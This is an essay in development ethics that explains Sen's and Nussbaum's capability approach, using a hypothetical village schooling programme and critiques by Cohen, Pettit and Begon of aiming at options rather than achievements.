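# Capabilities or functionings as the aim of development intervention

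## Functionings, capabilities and what an intervention can aim at

The capability approach is a framework in economics and philosophy for judging people's lives, and the policies that shape them, by what people are able to do and be. On this view, poverty is a lack of capability and development is the expansion of capability. The Indian economist Amartya Sen introduced the approach in a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?", and developed it through the 1980s. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, the United Nations Development Programme is among the bodies that have used the approach as a broader alternative to growth in income per head.

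The capability approach competes with two older yardsticks, income and satisfaction. In *The Concept of Development*, Sen (1988) used World Bank figures for 1984 to show the problem with income. South Africa had a national product of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while China had $310 and 69 years, and Sri Lanka $360 and 70 years. South Africa's unequal distribution of income explains part of the gap, but Sen's more basic point was that income is a means, and people differ in what they can get out of the same means. Satisfaction fails as a yardstick because people can become satisfied with very little.

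Anyone who gives up both measures still has to choose a target. A development programme can aim for particular achievements, such as children attending school, or it can aim to give people opportunities and let them decide whether to use them.

### Achievements and options

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished, attending school or cycling to work. Owning a bicycle is not a functioning. In the encyclopedia's example, a person without legs might be delighted with a bicycle, but it would not give her transport.

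A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, given the person's means, body and surroundings. Sen (1985) writes in *The Standard of Living* that "a functioning is an achievement, whereas a capability is the ability to achieve." A person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings open to her, of which she lives one. Robeyns points out in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* that in Sen's early writing each person has just one capability, meaning the whole set, while Nussbaum and most later writers speak of many capabilities, one for each functioning. The later usage is easier to work with, so long as "capability set" still means all the combinations open to a person.

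Sen's best-known illustration of the difference between functionings and capabilities compares two starving people. One is very poor and has no alternative, while the other has chosen not to eat for religious reasons. If they are equally undernourished, a nutrition survey would record no difference between them, but only the second person is fasting, because only that person could have eaten.

Sen used a thought experiment to argue that unused options matter to how well someone's life is going, and not only to how we describe it. Suppose a person can choose among four styles of life, A, B, C and D, and chooses A. Then B, C and D become unavailable. Sen claimed only that it is "not absurd" to see some loss in her standard of living, even though she can still have A, which she would have chosen anyway. He also granted that, for judging living standards, concentrating on functionings is right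 "to a great extent".

He proposed including the available options in the description of an achievement. Choosing x when one could have chosen anything in a set S is a "refined functioning", written x/S. Fasting is then choosing not to eat from a set that includes eating, while the poor person's set contains only not eating. An observer who records refined functionings still records what people do, but must also find out what else they could have done.

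### Sen's notation

The formal version starts with goods and ends with the lives a person could lead. Saith (2001), in *Capabilities*, illustrates it with the example of a person who owns a sack of rice and a bicycle.

Write xᵢ for the bundle of goods that person i has. A function c turns goods into their useful characteristics, here nutrition and transport. Characteristics belong to the goods and are the same whoever owns them. A second function, fᵢ, stands for one way in which person i can use those characteristics, and it carries the subscript because it depends on her body and circumstances. The resulting list of functionings, bᵢ, describes one life she could lead:

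bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ))

Saith's owner can cycle about, which burns energy, and end up [moderately nourished, transported]. Or he can leave the bicycle alone and be [well nourished, stationary]. With one bundle of goods and two ways of using it, his capability set has those two members. In general a person can get hold of any of several bundles, Xᵢ, and can use each in any of several ways, Fᵢ. Her capability set Qᵢ collects every result:

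Qᵢ(Xᵢ) = { bᵢ : bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ)), for some fᵢ in Fᵢ and some xᵢ in Xᵢ }

Conversion factors affect a person's capability set through Fᵢ. A conversion factor is anything personal, social or physical that affects how far a person can turn a resource into a functioning. Someone with an intestinal parasite may eat the same rice as a healthy person and still be poorly nourished. Climate, pollution, public services and relations between classes or ethnic groups can also affect this conversion, so people with equal goods can have unequal capability sets.

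A further function, vᵢ, gives each list of functionings a single number for how good that life is. *Sen on well being* (2011) quotes the passage in which Sen introduced it. Scoring a whole set of possible lives, including those nobody leads, is a separate and harder problem.

Saith notes that two people with the same capability set may choose different lives, and two people with different sets may choose the same life. Capabilities therefore cannot be measured by observing bᵢ alone, which reveals only one member of Qᵢ.

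### Nussbaum's three kinds of capability

Nussbaum distinguishes three kinds of capability. Basic capabilities are innate, such as a newborn's potential for language. Internal capabilities are developed traits and skills, such as the ability to speak or read, or the fitness to walk. Combined capabilities are internal capabilities together with outside conditions that let the person use them. A woman who can walk, but whom the law forbids to leave the house without a male relative, has the internal capability to go for a walk but not the combined one.

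Only the combined kind matches "capability" as defined above. In *Unpacking functionings and capabilities*, Robeyns (2014) describes it as internal capabilities plus external circumstances, and concludes that a government has to work on both. She likes the distinction but not the labels, arguing that an internal capability on its own is a skill or trait and gives nobody a real opportunity. The label "basic" is worse, because Sen uses "basic capability" differently, to mean the ability to reach a minimum level in crucial functionings, which is a notion for measuring poverty.

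### Two programmes for one village

In a hypothetical village, six of the forty girls of secondary-school age attend school. The nearest secondary school is nine kilometres away and charges fees. Men harass girls on the road. Most households rely on a daughter to fetch water in the morning. No law keeps any girl out, but a school can be formally open to someone who cannot afford to attend, as Sen remarked in an example that Saith repeats.

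Attending school is the functioning. Whether a girl has the matching capability depends on conversion factors that differ between households. A grant that covers the fee may be enough for a girl who lives near the road but useless to her cousin across the river. Capability also depends on which functionings can be achieved together. A girl may be able to attend school if her household goes short of water, or stay home and keep it supplied, but not attend school and have the household supplied. An official who asked only whether she could attend would correctly learn that she could, but not that her household would then go short of water.

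A programme aimed at capabilities removes the obstacles to girls' schooling. It builds a school nearby, runs a bus, makes the road safe and abolishes the fees. If fetching water keeps girls at home, it installs a pump. Nussbaum's distinction implies that the programme also needs catch-up teaching, because a girl who left primary school unable to read cannot follow secondary lessons even if the school is next door.

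A programme aimed at functionings makes attendance compulsory, perhaps with fines for parents, and sets the district officer an enrolment quota of, say, thirty-six girls out of forty. It may well provide the same school and buses as a programme aimed at capabilities, because fines do not bring in pupils whose families cannot obey the rule. The two programmes differ in how they treat a girl who could attend but does not. Staff in the capabilities programme find out whether something is still stopping her, and if nothing is, they leave her alone. In the functionings programme, she counts as a shortfall against the quota, so somebody has to bring her in.

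Their tests of success differ as well. The quota needs a head count. If the first programme opens its school and twenty-eight girls enrol, their enrolment shows that they were able to attend, but not whether the other twelve could have. For each of those twelve, an evaluator has to answer a counterfactual question: would she get to school and stay there if she chose to? That means checking distances, costs and safety, finding out whether her father would allow it, and talking to her.

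Having a capability may also be a matter of degree. Robeyns suggests that capabilities vary in robustness, the probability that a person who tries to achieve the functioning will succeed. A girl who depends on a bus that runs three days in five has some capability to get to school, but she can't easily plan an education around it.

The head count doesn't measure whether the girls have any option besides school. If all forty attend because they must, the quota programme has exceeded its target, but in Sen's notation their attendance may be x/{x}, schooling chosen from a set with one member. That isn't always a fair description of compulsion, since a legal requirement can also allow a girl to attend when her father would otherwise have kept her at home. Whether children should have the option of refusing school is a separate question.

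### The girl who says no

The evaluator may find that one of the twelve has a safe road, a running bus and willing parents, but doesn't want to go to secondary school. She may have weighed the matter and preferred to learn a trade from her aunt. Or she may have grown up knowing that girls like her don't go, and stopped wanting to long before there was a bus. In the second case she has an adaptive preference, which is a preference formed by adjusting to few or bad options.

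Sen illustrated the general problem with a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom social conditioning has made satisfied with his lot. He argued that this person's happiness cannot show that he is doing well. A 1985 passage reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the point to beggars, landless labourers, overworked servants and the "subjugated housewife reconciled to her role and her fate".

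This complicates the choice of target, because the girl behaves the same way whether she is choosing or resigned. If she is choosing, the capability programme has done everything it should for her, and compulsion would only take away her freedom to choose. If she is resigned, the opportunity has not reached her, and the requirement begins to look like the kinder policy.

Asking the girl what kind of life she would value, rather than whether she is satisfied, helps somewhat. Sen distinguished being content from valuing, since a person can still value something she has learned to be happy without. The girl may say she is satisfied, yet talk about nursing college when asked what she would value. This question works for someone who has given up hope but kept her values, but not for someone whose values have also adapted.

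Sen discussed a related difficulty, "value-endogeneity", in which development changes the values people use to judge it. His partial remedy is to call a change an improvement if it is better by both the values people held before it and those they hold after it. If a girl thinks school is pointless at thirteen but is glad of it at twenty, her schooling meets only the second condition, so the test does not settle whether it was an improvement, as Sen admits of such cases. Her later gratitude cannot settle the question by itself either, because schooling helped form that judgement.

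The opposite mistake is to treat the girl's refusal as proof of resignation. Poor girls also have ordinary reasons for declining school, such as bad teaching. Interviewing her is only a formality if no answer she could give would count as a real refusal.

### Paternalism and perfectionism

Paternalism means interfering with a person's liberty in order to prevent harm to her. It is soft if her choice was not voluntary and hard if it was. Stopping someone who is about to drink poison by mistake is soft paternalism. Stopping a competent adult from making a climb when she knows the risks is hard paternalism.

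In *Capability Paternalism*, Claassen (2014) argues that a capability approach prescribes paternalist government action to the extent that it requires promoting specific functionings instead of the corresponding capabilities. Capability theorists usually reply that they promote functionings only as an exception. Claassen thinks this reply needs scrutiny, because he sorts the exceptions Nussbaum allows into five categories and considers them more or less unavoidable in a capability theory.

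In the village, the school, the bus and the pump interfere with no girl's liberty. The attendance rule does. Take a girl of seventeen, old enough to have a serious claim to decide, and suppose that the rule exists for her own good. If her refusal was voluntary, the rule is hard paternalism towards her. If resignation has gone so deep that the refusal was not really hers, the rule is soft, and far fewer people object to that. So the unanswered question about her preference also determines which kind of paternalism the programme is practising. (Fining her parents is a different matter, since the harm in question is to their daughter and not to themselves.)

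Sen narrows the charge of paternalism to cases where someone rejects a person's own evaluation of her life, which may differ from what makes her happy. He was answering utilitarians who had argued that any departure from a person's own utility must be paternalist. In his sense, it is paternalist to overrule what a girl values, but not to overrule her contentment for the sake of something she herself values.

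Critics can also charge an intervention with perfectionism, even when it coerces no one. Their objection is that choosing which capabilities to provide already favours one idea of the good life. The planners built a secondary school, but they could have endowed a religious house or a weaving workshop, which some families might have preferred. Sen accepts the premise, writing that picking out certain doings and beings as valuable is itself an exercise in valuation. He declines to fix a list of capabilities and leaves the selection to public reasoning and democratic decision. Nussbaum instead argues philosophically for a list of central capabilities, each with a threshold, the minimum level that a just society guarantees to everyone.

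The perfectionist charge applies to both programmes in the village, but the paternalist charge applies only to the one with the attendance rule. Dropping the rule would therefore answer only the paternalist charge. The perfectionist charge would be weaker if the village had settled on a school through its own public discussion, though a family that lost the vote could still make it.

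## Why Sen and Nussbaum aim at options

Sen and Nussbaum both hold that policy should give people real options and let them decide whether to use them, with some exceptions, chiefly for children. Sen starts from what other measures of advantage leave out, and Nussbaum from what a life with human dignity requires. This difference matters in deciding which options a government should provide, since Nussbaum proposes a list while Sen declines to fix one permanently.

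### What income and satisfaction miss

Sen's comparison of South Africa with China and Sri Lanka showed that income is a poor guide to how long people live. Money also buys different things in different societies. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) borrows Adam Smith's observation that the clothes a person needs "to appear in public without shame" depend on what other people wear, and may cost more in a rich society.

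The philosopher John Rawls favored distributing resources because a government that distributes only general-purpose means, which he called primary goods, need not judge anyone's idea of a good life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen replies that this is less neutral than it looks. Even if everyone had the same idea of a good life and the same goods, differences in conversion factors would leave some people less able to live that life.

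Satisfaction is a misleading measure because people can stop wanting what they have long been denied, and these adaptive preferences can hide deprivation where it has lasted longest. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, concludes that a planner who judges by satisfaction will favour the status quo. If a district prioritised villages for a new school by how many girls complained of not having one, a village whose girls had given up hope would come last.

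These are good arguments against aiming at income or satisfaction, but a planner could accept them and still count achievements rather than options. The Human Development Index, which Sen helped the economist Mahbub ul Haq design for the United Nations, does roughly that. It combines longevity, schooling and income per head, and does not measure what people could have done instead. So Sen needs a further reason to care about options that people do not use.

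### Freedom in itself and as a means

Sen uses the example of a woman called Natasha to separate two ways of losing freedom. Natasha has decided, after some thought, to go out this evening. If authoritarian guardians of society order her to go out, Sen argues, they still violate her freedom, because they force the action on her. This is a loss in what he calls the process aspect of freedom. If they instead make her stay at home and polish other people's shoes, they also take away her chance to do what she wanted, which is a loss in the opportunity aspect. Capabilities measure opportunity, and Sen grants that they cannot deal adequately with process.

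The example explains why a girl who wants to go to school might still resent a law that compels her, but it doesn't establish that policy should aim at options. A planner could agree that forcing Natasha is wrong and still judge policies by what people achieve, as long as nobody forced them. To justify making options the target, Sen has to show that they matter even when no one is using force.

Sen's contrast between fasting and starving comes closer to doing this. In his later version, the person fasting is Gandhi, whose protest against British rule depended on his having the option to eat. Another example applies the distinction to policy. The strong case for leaving an immigrant free to keep her ancestors' customs does not support making her keep them. A government that measured its success by the number of households practising the old customs would have a reason to discourage anyone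 from giving them up.

The political philosopher Susan Okin objected that Sen stretches the word "freedom" to cover everything of value, including good health. Sen replied that being healthy is a functioning, not a freedom. The freedom is having the opportunity to be healthy and deciding whether to use it. This distinction keeps the terms clear, but it fits Gandhi, who chose to fast, better than it fits most of public health, because most people who drink clean water avoid cholera without having decided to.

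Freedom is also a means to other things. Sen traces many of the worst deprivations to a lack of alternatives, rather than to the idleness that an older literature blamed for poverty. In his account, people have starved because they had no other way to live. Nussbaum (2015), in *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, adds that the presence of capabilities in a society encourages people to hope and prevents pessimistic adaptive preferences from forming. If she is right, the bus in the village might eventually change the mind of a girl who has given up on school, or keep her younger sister from giving up, without anyone compelling either of them. Testing this causal claim would mean finding out what people come to want after an option opens.

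### Patients and agents

A policy can treat people as patients, to whom good or bad things happen, or as agents, who pursue aims of their own. Crocker's *Sen and Deliberative Democracy* (2006) describes Sen's approach as evaluating development policies by how far they promote, protect and restore agency.

Treating people as patients misdescribes them, because even the very poor have aims a planner may not have thought of. The development researcher Sabina Alkire asked participants in projects in Pakistan what they valued. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her work showed that very poor people can reasonably value things besides material well-being, such as religion and taking part in social life. A planner who looked only at incomes would have missed these benefits.

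Treating people as recipients can also serve them badly. Suppose district officials think of families this way and pay the village school for every girl on its register. Parents who need a daughter to fetch water may register her and keep her at home, so enrolment rises while she learns nothing. An official who saw the parents as people with reasons for what they do would have asked about the need for water before setting up the payments.

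Nussbaum thinks agency matters especially for women, because societies have often treated them as passive dependents. She objects to satisfaction as a goal for development for a similar reason. Satisfaction is a state, so aiming at it understates the importance of what a person does for herself.

None of this rules out achievements as a goal. An official can consult every family and still want thirty-six girls in school. Respect for agency is a reason against the quota only when a girl has heard the case for school and decided not to go.

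### Who sets the weights

Options differ in importance, so someone has to weigh them against each other. Sen thinks people should do this through public reasoning, and he regards the need for it as a strength of his approach. Economists who measure advantage by income also use weights, namely market prices, but they do not have to defend them publicly.

The right weights for different capabilities depend on circumstances. The ability to be well nourished may deserve priority when people are dying of hunger in their homes, while shelter may deserve more weight when they have enough to eat but no protection from the weather. Sen therefore rejects any strict ranking in which the tiniest gain in one capability outweighs the largest gain in another.

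A community can often choose between policies without agreeing on exact weights. In an example of Sen's that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, people hold four views about what literacy is worth relative to health: ½, ⅓, ¼ and ⅕. One policy provides one unit of literacy and two of health, and another provides two units of literacy and one of health. If w is the weight on literacy, the first policy is worth w + 2 and the second is worth 2w + 1. The first is better whenever w is less than 1, so people holding any of the four views would choose it.

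The agreement has limits. If the same people must choose between three units of literacy and one unit of health, they compare 3w with 1. The person whose weight is ½ prefers the literacy, the person whose weight is ⅓ is indifferent, and the other two prefer the health, so the group will need more discussion or a vote.

For Sen, however, public reasoning requires more than a vote, because a claim about which capabilities matter has to survive open and informed scrutiny. He wants that scrutiny to include outsiders, since people in one society may share a prejudice, and also the society's own dissenters. Treating imprisoned Iranian dissidents as ambassadors of Western values, he says, would add insult to their imprisonment. If the men of the village decided without the women that girls had no use for a secondary school, their decision would fail this test.

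### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum wants a firmer basis, and in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* she starts from human dignity. She asks what a life worthy of that dignity must make available, drawing on Marx's idea of "truly human functioning", and arrives at ten central capabilities.

| Capability | What a person must be able to do or be, in brief |
|---|---|
| Life | Live to the end of a life of normal length |
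| Bodily health | Have good health, including reproductive health, with adequate food and shelter |
| Bodily integrity | Move about freely, be safe from assault, and have sexual and reproductive choice |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Think and create with the help of an adequate education, and speak and worship freely |
| Emotions | Love, grieve and feel justified anger, without a development blighted by fear |
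| Practical reason | Form a view of what is good and reflect critically on how to live |
| Affiliation | Live with and care about others, and have others treat her as an equal |
| Other species | Live with concern for animals, plants and nature |
| Play | Laugh, play and enjoy recreation |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, and hold property and seek work on equal terms |

Nussbaum holds that a society falls short of full justice, however rich it is, if it fails to guarantee every citizen an appropriate threshold level of all ten central capabilities. The guarantee applies to each person separately, so a household's prosperity does not make up for a wife's being unable to leave the house. A government also may not neglect one capability to promote the others, although Nussbaum accepts that it may have to set temporary priorities.

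How much a society owes people depends on the capability. Equality seems important for voting and religious freedom. A just society can give people equal access to the conditions for health, but luck will still affect who is healthy. A society need not worry at all about the ability to play basketball.

To meet its obligations, a government must do more than leave people alone. Women with a legal right to vote may still lack the capability to vote if men threaten them with violence for leaving home. Nussbaum argues that her approach supports India's constitutional amendments guaranteeing women a third of the seats on village councils.

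Nussbaum's respect for pluralism affects her list of capabilities. She keeps the items general so that each democracy can specify them for itself. A free speech law that suits Germany might be too restrictive in the United States. She also offers the list for political purposes only, and hopes, as Rawls did for his own principles, that people of different religions and philosophies can accept it for their own reasons. Finally, she makes capability the political goal and leaves citizens to decide which capabilities to exercise.

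### The Amish and the vote

Nussbaum illustrates this with the American Amish, who believe it is wrong to take part in political life but endorse the right of citizens to vote. If the law gives everyone a real opportunity to vote, an Amish woman can support the law and stay at home on election day with a clear conscience. If the law makes voting compulsory, she has to do something she believes is wrong or accept the penalty. Nussbaum says the Amish would feel deeply violated by such a law.

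The case also shows why counting voters is a poor substitute for asking who could have voted. If a law took the vote away from the Amish, the woman would still abstain. In Sen's notation, her set of options would shrink from voting and abstaining to abstaining alone. Turnout would be unchanged, although she would have lost a political right.

A supporter of compulsory voting could propose an exemption for religious objectors. That would spare the Amish woman the penalty, but she would have to explain her beliefs to an official and hope he recognised them. Someone with a less familiar reason for abstaining would still have to vote. A policy that aims at the capability to vote doesn't require anyone to justify abstaining.

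The Amish example works well because the Amish, as Nussbaum describes them, object only to their own participation. She argues that a woman who thinks the seclusion of women is right can also endorse liberties for all women, even if she will hardly use them herself. This is harder for her than for the Amish, because her belief is partly about how other women should live. A father in the village who thinks no girl should study past primary school will object to the bus as much as to the attendance rule.

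So aiming at capability accommodates people who want to decline an option for themselves, but not those who want to deny it to others. Nussbaum does not try to accommodate the second group. She respects lives lived under an authoritarian religion so long as the society firmly guarantees certain basic opportunities and ways out.

### Whether freedom can be the goal

Nussbaum disagrees with Sen over his 1999 book *Development as Freedom*, which she reads as suggesting that freedom is a general good and that capabilities are instances of it. She thinks this makes the goal too vague, partly because freedoms conflict. If businesses are free to pollute, citizens are less free to enjoy a clean environment, and if rich people are free to make large campaign donations, everyone else's vote is worth less. Such conflicts are inherent in freedom, because a person is free to do something only if other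 people are not free to stop her. An instruction to increase freedom is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose freedom to do what.

Some freedoms are also trivial, such as the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet. How strongly people want a freedom does not show how important it is. A motorcyclist might pay a good deal to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. Nussbaum still holds that justice requires the right to vote but not the right to ride without a helmet.

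Other freedoms are bad. In most societies husbands long had the freedom to have sex with their wives without their consent, and men have greatly resented laws that took it away. Nussbaum argues more generally that nobody can pursue justice between the sexes without limiting the freedom of men.

Sen responded in a public discussion in Bielefeld in July 2001. According to Nussbaum, he said that freedom is always good in itself but people can use it badly, just as male strength is good but men can use it to beat women. She replies that some freedoms are unjust by definition, such as a man's freedom to rape his wife without penalty or an employer's freedom to discriminate by race.

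Nussbaum has the better of this exchange. A strong man can dig a well or carry a child, but a husband can do nothing with impunity for rape except commit rape or refrain. A defender of Sen might answer that the valuable thing is some wider freedom, such as privacy at home, and that rape is a misuse of it. But this answer saves the freedom by describing its content differently, and Nussbaum's whole complaint is that content matters. (Some philosophers do value freedom whatever its content, for reasons that go beyond the comparison with strength.)

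However, she may not be criticising Sen's considered view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he is concerned with people's ability to live lives they have "reason to value", a phrase that already includes an ethical judgement about the options. On that reading, impunity for rape adds nothing to a husband's capability, because he has no reason to value it, and being free to ride without a helmet adds very little.

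The reading protects Sen from the examples by conceding that freedom alone does not set the goal, since "reason to value" now selects among freedoms. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen, who rejects perfectionism, cannot make this selection without perfectionist assumptions.

### One list or many

If content matters, someone has to decide what it should be. Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, explained why he would not supply a fixed list of capabilities, and he developed his reasons in *Human Rights and Capabilities*. He often makes lists himself, but he objects to a single, complete and permanent list that theorists draw up without public discussion. A capability left off such a list would have zero weight in every exercise, whatever the exercise was for.

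He offers three reasons why that would be dogmatic. First, people use lists for different purposes. The Human Development Index, for instance, needed a very short one that available statistics could support. Second, conditions change. In 1947 it was reasonable for newly independent India to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet has since made access to communication an important capability. Third, public discussion can improve people's understanding even when conditions stay the same. Feminist economists, for example, drew attention to freedoms that others had barely recognised, such as freedom from fixed family roles.

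These reasons count against a list presented as final, but Nussbaum does not present hers that way. She calls it open-ended, has revised it before and expects to revise it again. A government could bring internet access under what she already says about education, affiliation and political participation. She offers the list specifically to state the minimum that justice requires, and Sen himself calls it extremely useful for specifying minimal rights against deprivation.

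Because the list is general, it is adaptable but gives limited guidance. If a district can afford the pump or the bus but not both, the list implies that the villagers are entitled to both health and education, but not which the district should provide this year. To decide that, the district needs weights of the kind Sen describes. Nussbaum's view leaves room for such weights because it allows temporary priorities.

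Nussbaum's best argument for a list of capabilities starts from a view she shares with Sen, that capabilities matter in themselves. If they do, girls' education is important even in a nation that doesn't value it, and critics may say so before the nation agrees. Nussbaum observes that Gandhi and Martin Luther King were justified long before most people accepted what they said. She thinks leaving basic entitlements unspecified is especially dangerous for women, because many traditional conceptions of justice have made them second-class citizens.

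Sen can accept most of this. His test is whether a claim would survive open discussion, and a society that silences women has not held one. But open discussion requires freedom of speech, some education and enough safety to take part. A majority that voted these away would be abolishing the procedure that was supposed to justify its vote. Sen's position therefore commits him to protecting a few capabilities, whatever the majority prefers. That supports part of Nussbaum's list, but not the items on play and other species, since people could hold an open discussion without either.

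Sen and Nussbaum disagree partly because they have different aims. Nussbaum wants a conception of justice definite enough to guide a constitution. She argues that if it offered citizens only "freedom understood as capability", nobody could tell whether a given society was just. Sen denies that he has a capability-based theory of justice, except in the loose way that people say "England" when they mean Britain. He thinks a theory of justice must also consider fair process. Women tend to live longer than men who receive the same care, so someone who wanted only to equalise the capability to live long could argue for giving women less medical attention. Sen thinks fairness can rule that out. Baujard and Gilardone (2015), in *Sen is not a capability theorist*, likewise argue that his idea of justice does not consist in defending a capability theory. Sen therefore doesn't need to produce a list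 like Nussbaum's, but people writing a constitution still have to decide which capabilities it will guarantee.

Sen and Nussbaum would still disagree about some cases. Suppose the villagers, women included, hear all the arguments, listen to outside critics, and decide that recreation deserves no public protection. If some of them then have no chance to play, Nussbaum would say the village is treating them unjustly. Sen could urge the villagers to build a playground, but he could not overrule them by appealing to a list.

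## Why critics aim at achievements instead

If a district opens a free clinic and a sick man stays at home, he is still sick. Critics of Sen and Nussbaum think a theory of justice should treat this as a loss, even though the man had a real opportunity to get well. One of them, the philosopher Henry Richardson, held that what surely matters is "whether individuals are living well" (quoted in Begon 2015, *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*).

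Defenders of capability admit that their aim has a drawback. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, identifies the people who suffer from it as those who starve when they could have eaten, go homeless when they could have had shelter, or miss medical care they could have received. Some critics would avoid this problem by counting functionings instead of capabilities. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen wanted to count both.

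### Benefits that nobody chooses

Cohen published his objection in the early 1990s, in a paper that shares its title with Sen's 1979 lecture and went online in 2016. In *Equality of What?*, Cohen (2016) asks in what respect egalitarians should want people to be equal. He accepts much of Sen's answer, including the case against measuring goods. He also agrees that satisfaction is too narrow a measure, because goods do more for people than please them. Food, for example, nourishes people, which is different from both having the food and feeling satisfied by it.

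Cohen calls this middle ground "midfare", meaning the states that goods produce in a person and that explain how satisfied or dissatisfied she is. Midfare includes capabilities, since a bicycle can give its owner the ability to travel, and what she achieves by using them, such as riding to market. It also includes benefits she receives without doing anything. Milk nourishes a baby as well as pleasing it, and parents do not feed a baby only for the pleasure, yet the baby has exercised no capability. Adults benefit in the same way from sunshine, a nutrient drip, or living where there is no malaria.

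Sen's criticisms of income and satisfaction show that we should look at midfare, meaning everything between goods and satisfaction, but capability is only part of midfare. As Pettit reconstructs Cohen's charge, Sen reached his conclusion by using "capability" in two senses, first for all of midfare and then for the freedom to achieve things. Cohen complained that the result was an "athletic" picture of well-being, in which a benefit counts only if the person gets it by her own activity.

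Sen answered that he had never intended athleticism, and that words like "capability" and "achieving" had misled Cohen. Other people's choices, including public policy, can greatly increase what a person is able to achieve, and Sen counted that as an increase in her freedom. As Olsaretti (2005) sets out Cohen's charge, the capability approach either takes an implausibly active view of well-being or defines freedom too broadly. Sen's reply leaves him open to the second objection. If a ministry drains a swamp without asking anyone, and Sen says the villagers are now freer because they no longer catch malaria, he seems to be calling a benefit a freedom. Okin made a similar accusation against him.

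### Control without effort

Pettit defends Sen by distinguishing control over an outcome from bringing it about. Sen had described an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment because she would have refused it. She makes no choice and does nothing, but what happens to her still depends on what she wants, so in Pettit's terms her preference is decisive.

A preference is decisive only if the person gets the outcome because she prefers it, not by luck, and would have got the alternative had she preferred that. Without this condition, a prisoner could become free by learning to like his cell. Pettit adds that the person's control must not depend on the favour of someone who can withdraw it at will, since otherwise a subject could become free by learning to flatter his master. Police who prevent muggings can meet these conditions, provided they act because citizens want protection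 and would have to change their ways if they stopped providing it.

This deals with many of the benefits that adults receive passively. A woman can have some control over whether her valley is free of malaria without doing anything herself, if the authorities have to answer to her and her neighbours. But it does not deal with the baby, because a newborn has no considered view about nourishment for its parents to follow. They would feed it even if it seemed to prefer to starve, and the milk would still be good for it. Robeyns notes that capability theorists all agree to make an exception for infants and focus on their functionings. But that is an exception in policy, and it does not answer Cohen's example, which is about what well-being consists in. If nourishment is good for a baby apart from any freedom, it is hard to see why it would stop being good in that way when the baby grows up.

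Pettit also has to explain why capability should take priority over people's prospects of functioning well. He considers the argument that people should be able to refuse food or shelter, but doubts that it will persuade anyone who isn't already convinced. If this ability lowers the general level of nourishment and housing, critics will call it a luxury. They can also explain why it seems more important than it is. Nearly any programme that gives people enough to eat also leaves them able not to eat, but that doesn't show that anyone should give up food to have the option.

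Pettit puts more weight on a thought experiment about an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his fortune on his poorest subjects. The ruler hires excellent teachers from abroad, subsidises public helicopters and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals in the world. His subjects flourish, and he is happy to let them decline any of this help. Pettit thinks they have good prospects but lack capabilities, because everything depends on the ruler's favour. In a variation, they can improve their prospects further by fawning on the ruler's family and friends, and Pettit expects most readers to find this repellent.

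The ruler's subjects do lack something important, namely security. It isn't obvious that they also lack an option, since they can already refuse the hospital. A planner who aims at functionings can care about security too, as in a proposal by Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit that Robeyns describes. They argue that what matters for the most disadvantaged is whether functionings are secure, and that the risk of losing one makes a person's situation worse even if the loss never comes. An enforceable legal right to treatment would give the ruler's subjects this security, whether or not the law also let them refuse treatment.

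Pettit anticipates this argument and replies that an agency with the power to stop people opting out presumably also has the power to stop them opting in, so they would still have to stay in its favour. That is plausible for an absolute ruler, but much less so for a pension office whose statute obliges it both to collect contributions from every worker and to pay every retired one. The court that allows the office to collect would also order it to pay. The thought experiment therefore gives a good reason not to leave people dependent on favour, but a weaker reason to prefer opportunities to guaranteed achievements.

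### A goal for governments

Begon defends capability in the opposite way, by agreeing with Cohen that freedom requires control. She thinks Sen conceded too much by relaxing this requirement. Sen saw no relevant difference between a disabled woman whom volunteers always help to leave her house and one whose servants must obey her. Begon thinks there is a difference, because the volunteers may stop coming, and in the meantime the woman may have to work to keep their goodwill.

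Begon argues that capability theorists can offer capability as an account of what governments should distribute, and need not offer it as an account of well-being. A theory of justice can admit that a drip is good for a patient whether or not she had any say in it, and still make control the aim of policy. Cohen had distinguished two things of value in a successful exercise of freedom, that the world is as the person wants it and that she made it so. He thought the second sometimes mattered little. Begon replies that it matters a great deal in politics, because a government that improves people's lives without consulting them treats them as unfit to decide.

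Malaria is a hard case for the view that development should aim at capabilities rather than functionings. Olsaretti thought it implausible that a government should give people control over whether there is malaria around them when it could simply eradicate the disease. Begon accepts that people should have this control. Since no resident can decide whether an area has malaria without also deciding for her neighbours, Begon argues that residents should decide together, with each person's preference counting equally. She calls their joint control a collective capability.

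She limits what such a group may do. Its members must be the people the decision affects, it should decide only what individuals cannot decide separately, and it should leave each member in control of the central parts of her own life. A majority could therefore require a vaccine against a serious disease if the vaccine had no side effects and worked only when most people had it. It probably could not require a vaccine that made half the recipients infertile.

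Begon recognises that one voter in a large valley controls very little. She answers that the point of control is respect, not getting the outcome one wants. On her view, losing a vote is no insult to a citizen, but never being asked is, even if she would have voted for the policy. This is consistent, but a woman who votes for spraying, loses, and catches malaria has had her say and is still ill. Anyone who thinks her illness is what matters for justice will remain unconvinced, and Begon says she is not trying to convert those unmoved by autonomy.

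On well-being, then, Cohen seems to be right, and Begon's defence works because it doesn't dispute this. Gasper (2002), in *Is Sen's Capability Approach an Adequate Basis for Considering Human Development?*, reached a similar position from development studies. He suggests reading Sen's priority for capability as a policy rule, to "let people make their own mistakes", rather than as a claim that capabilities are worth more than functionings. He thinks functionings are much closer to well-being.

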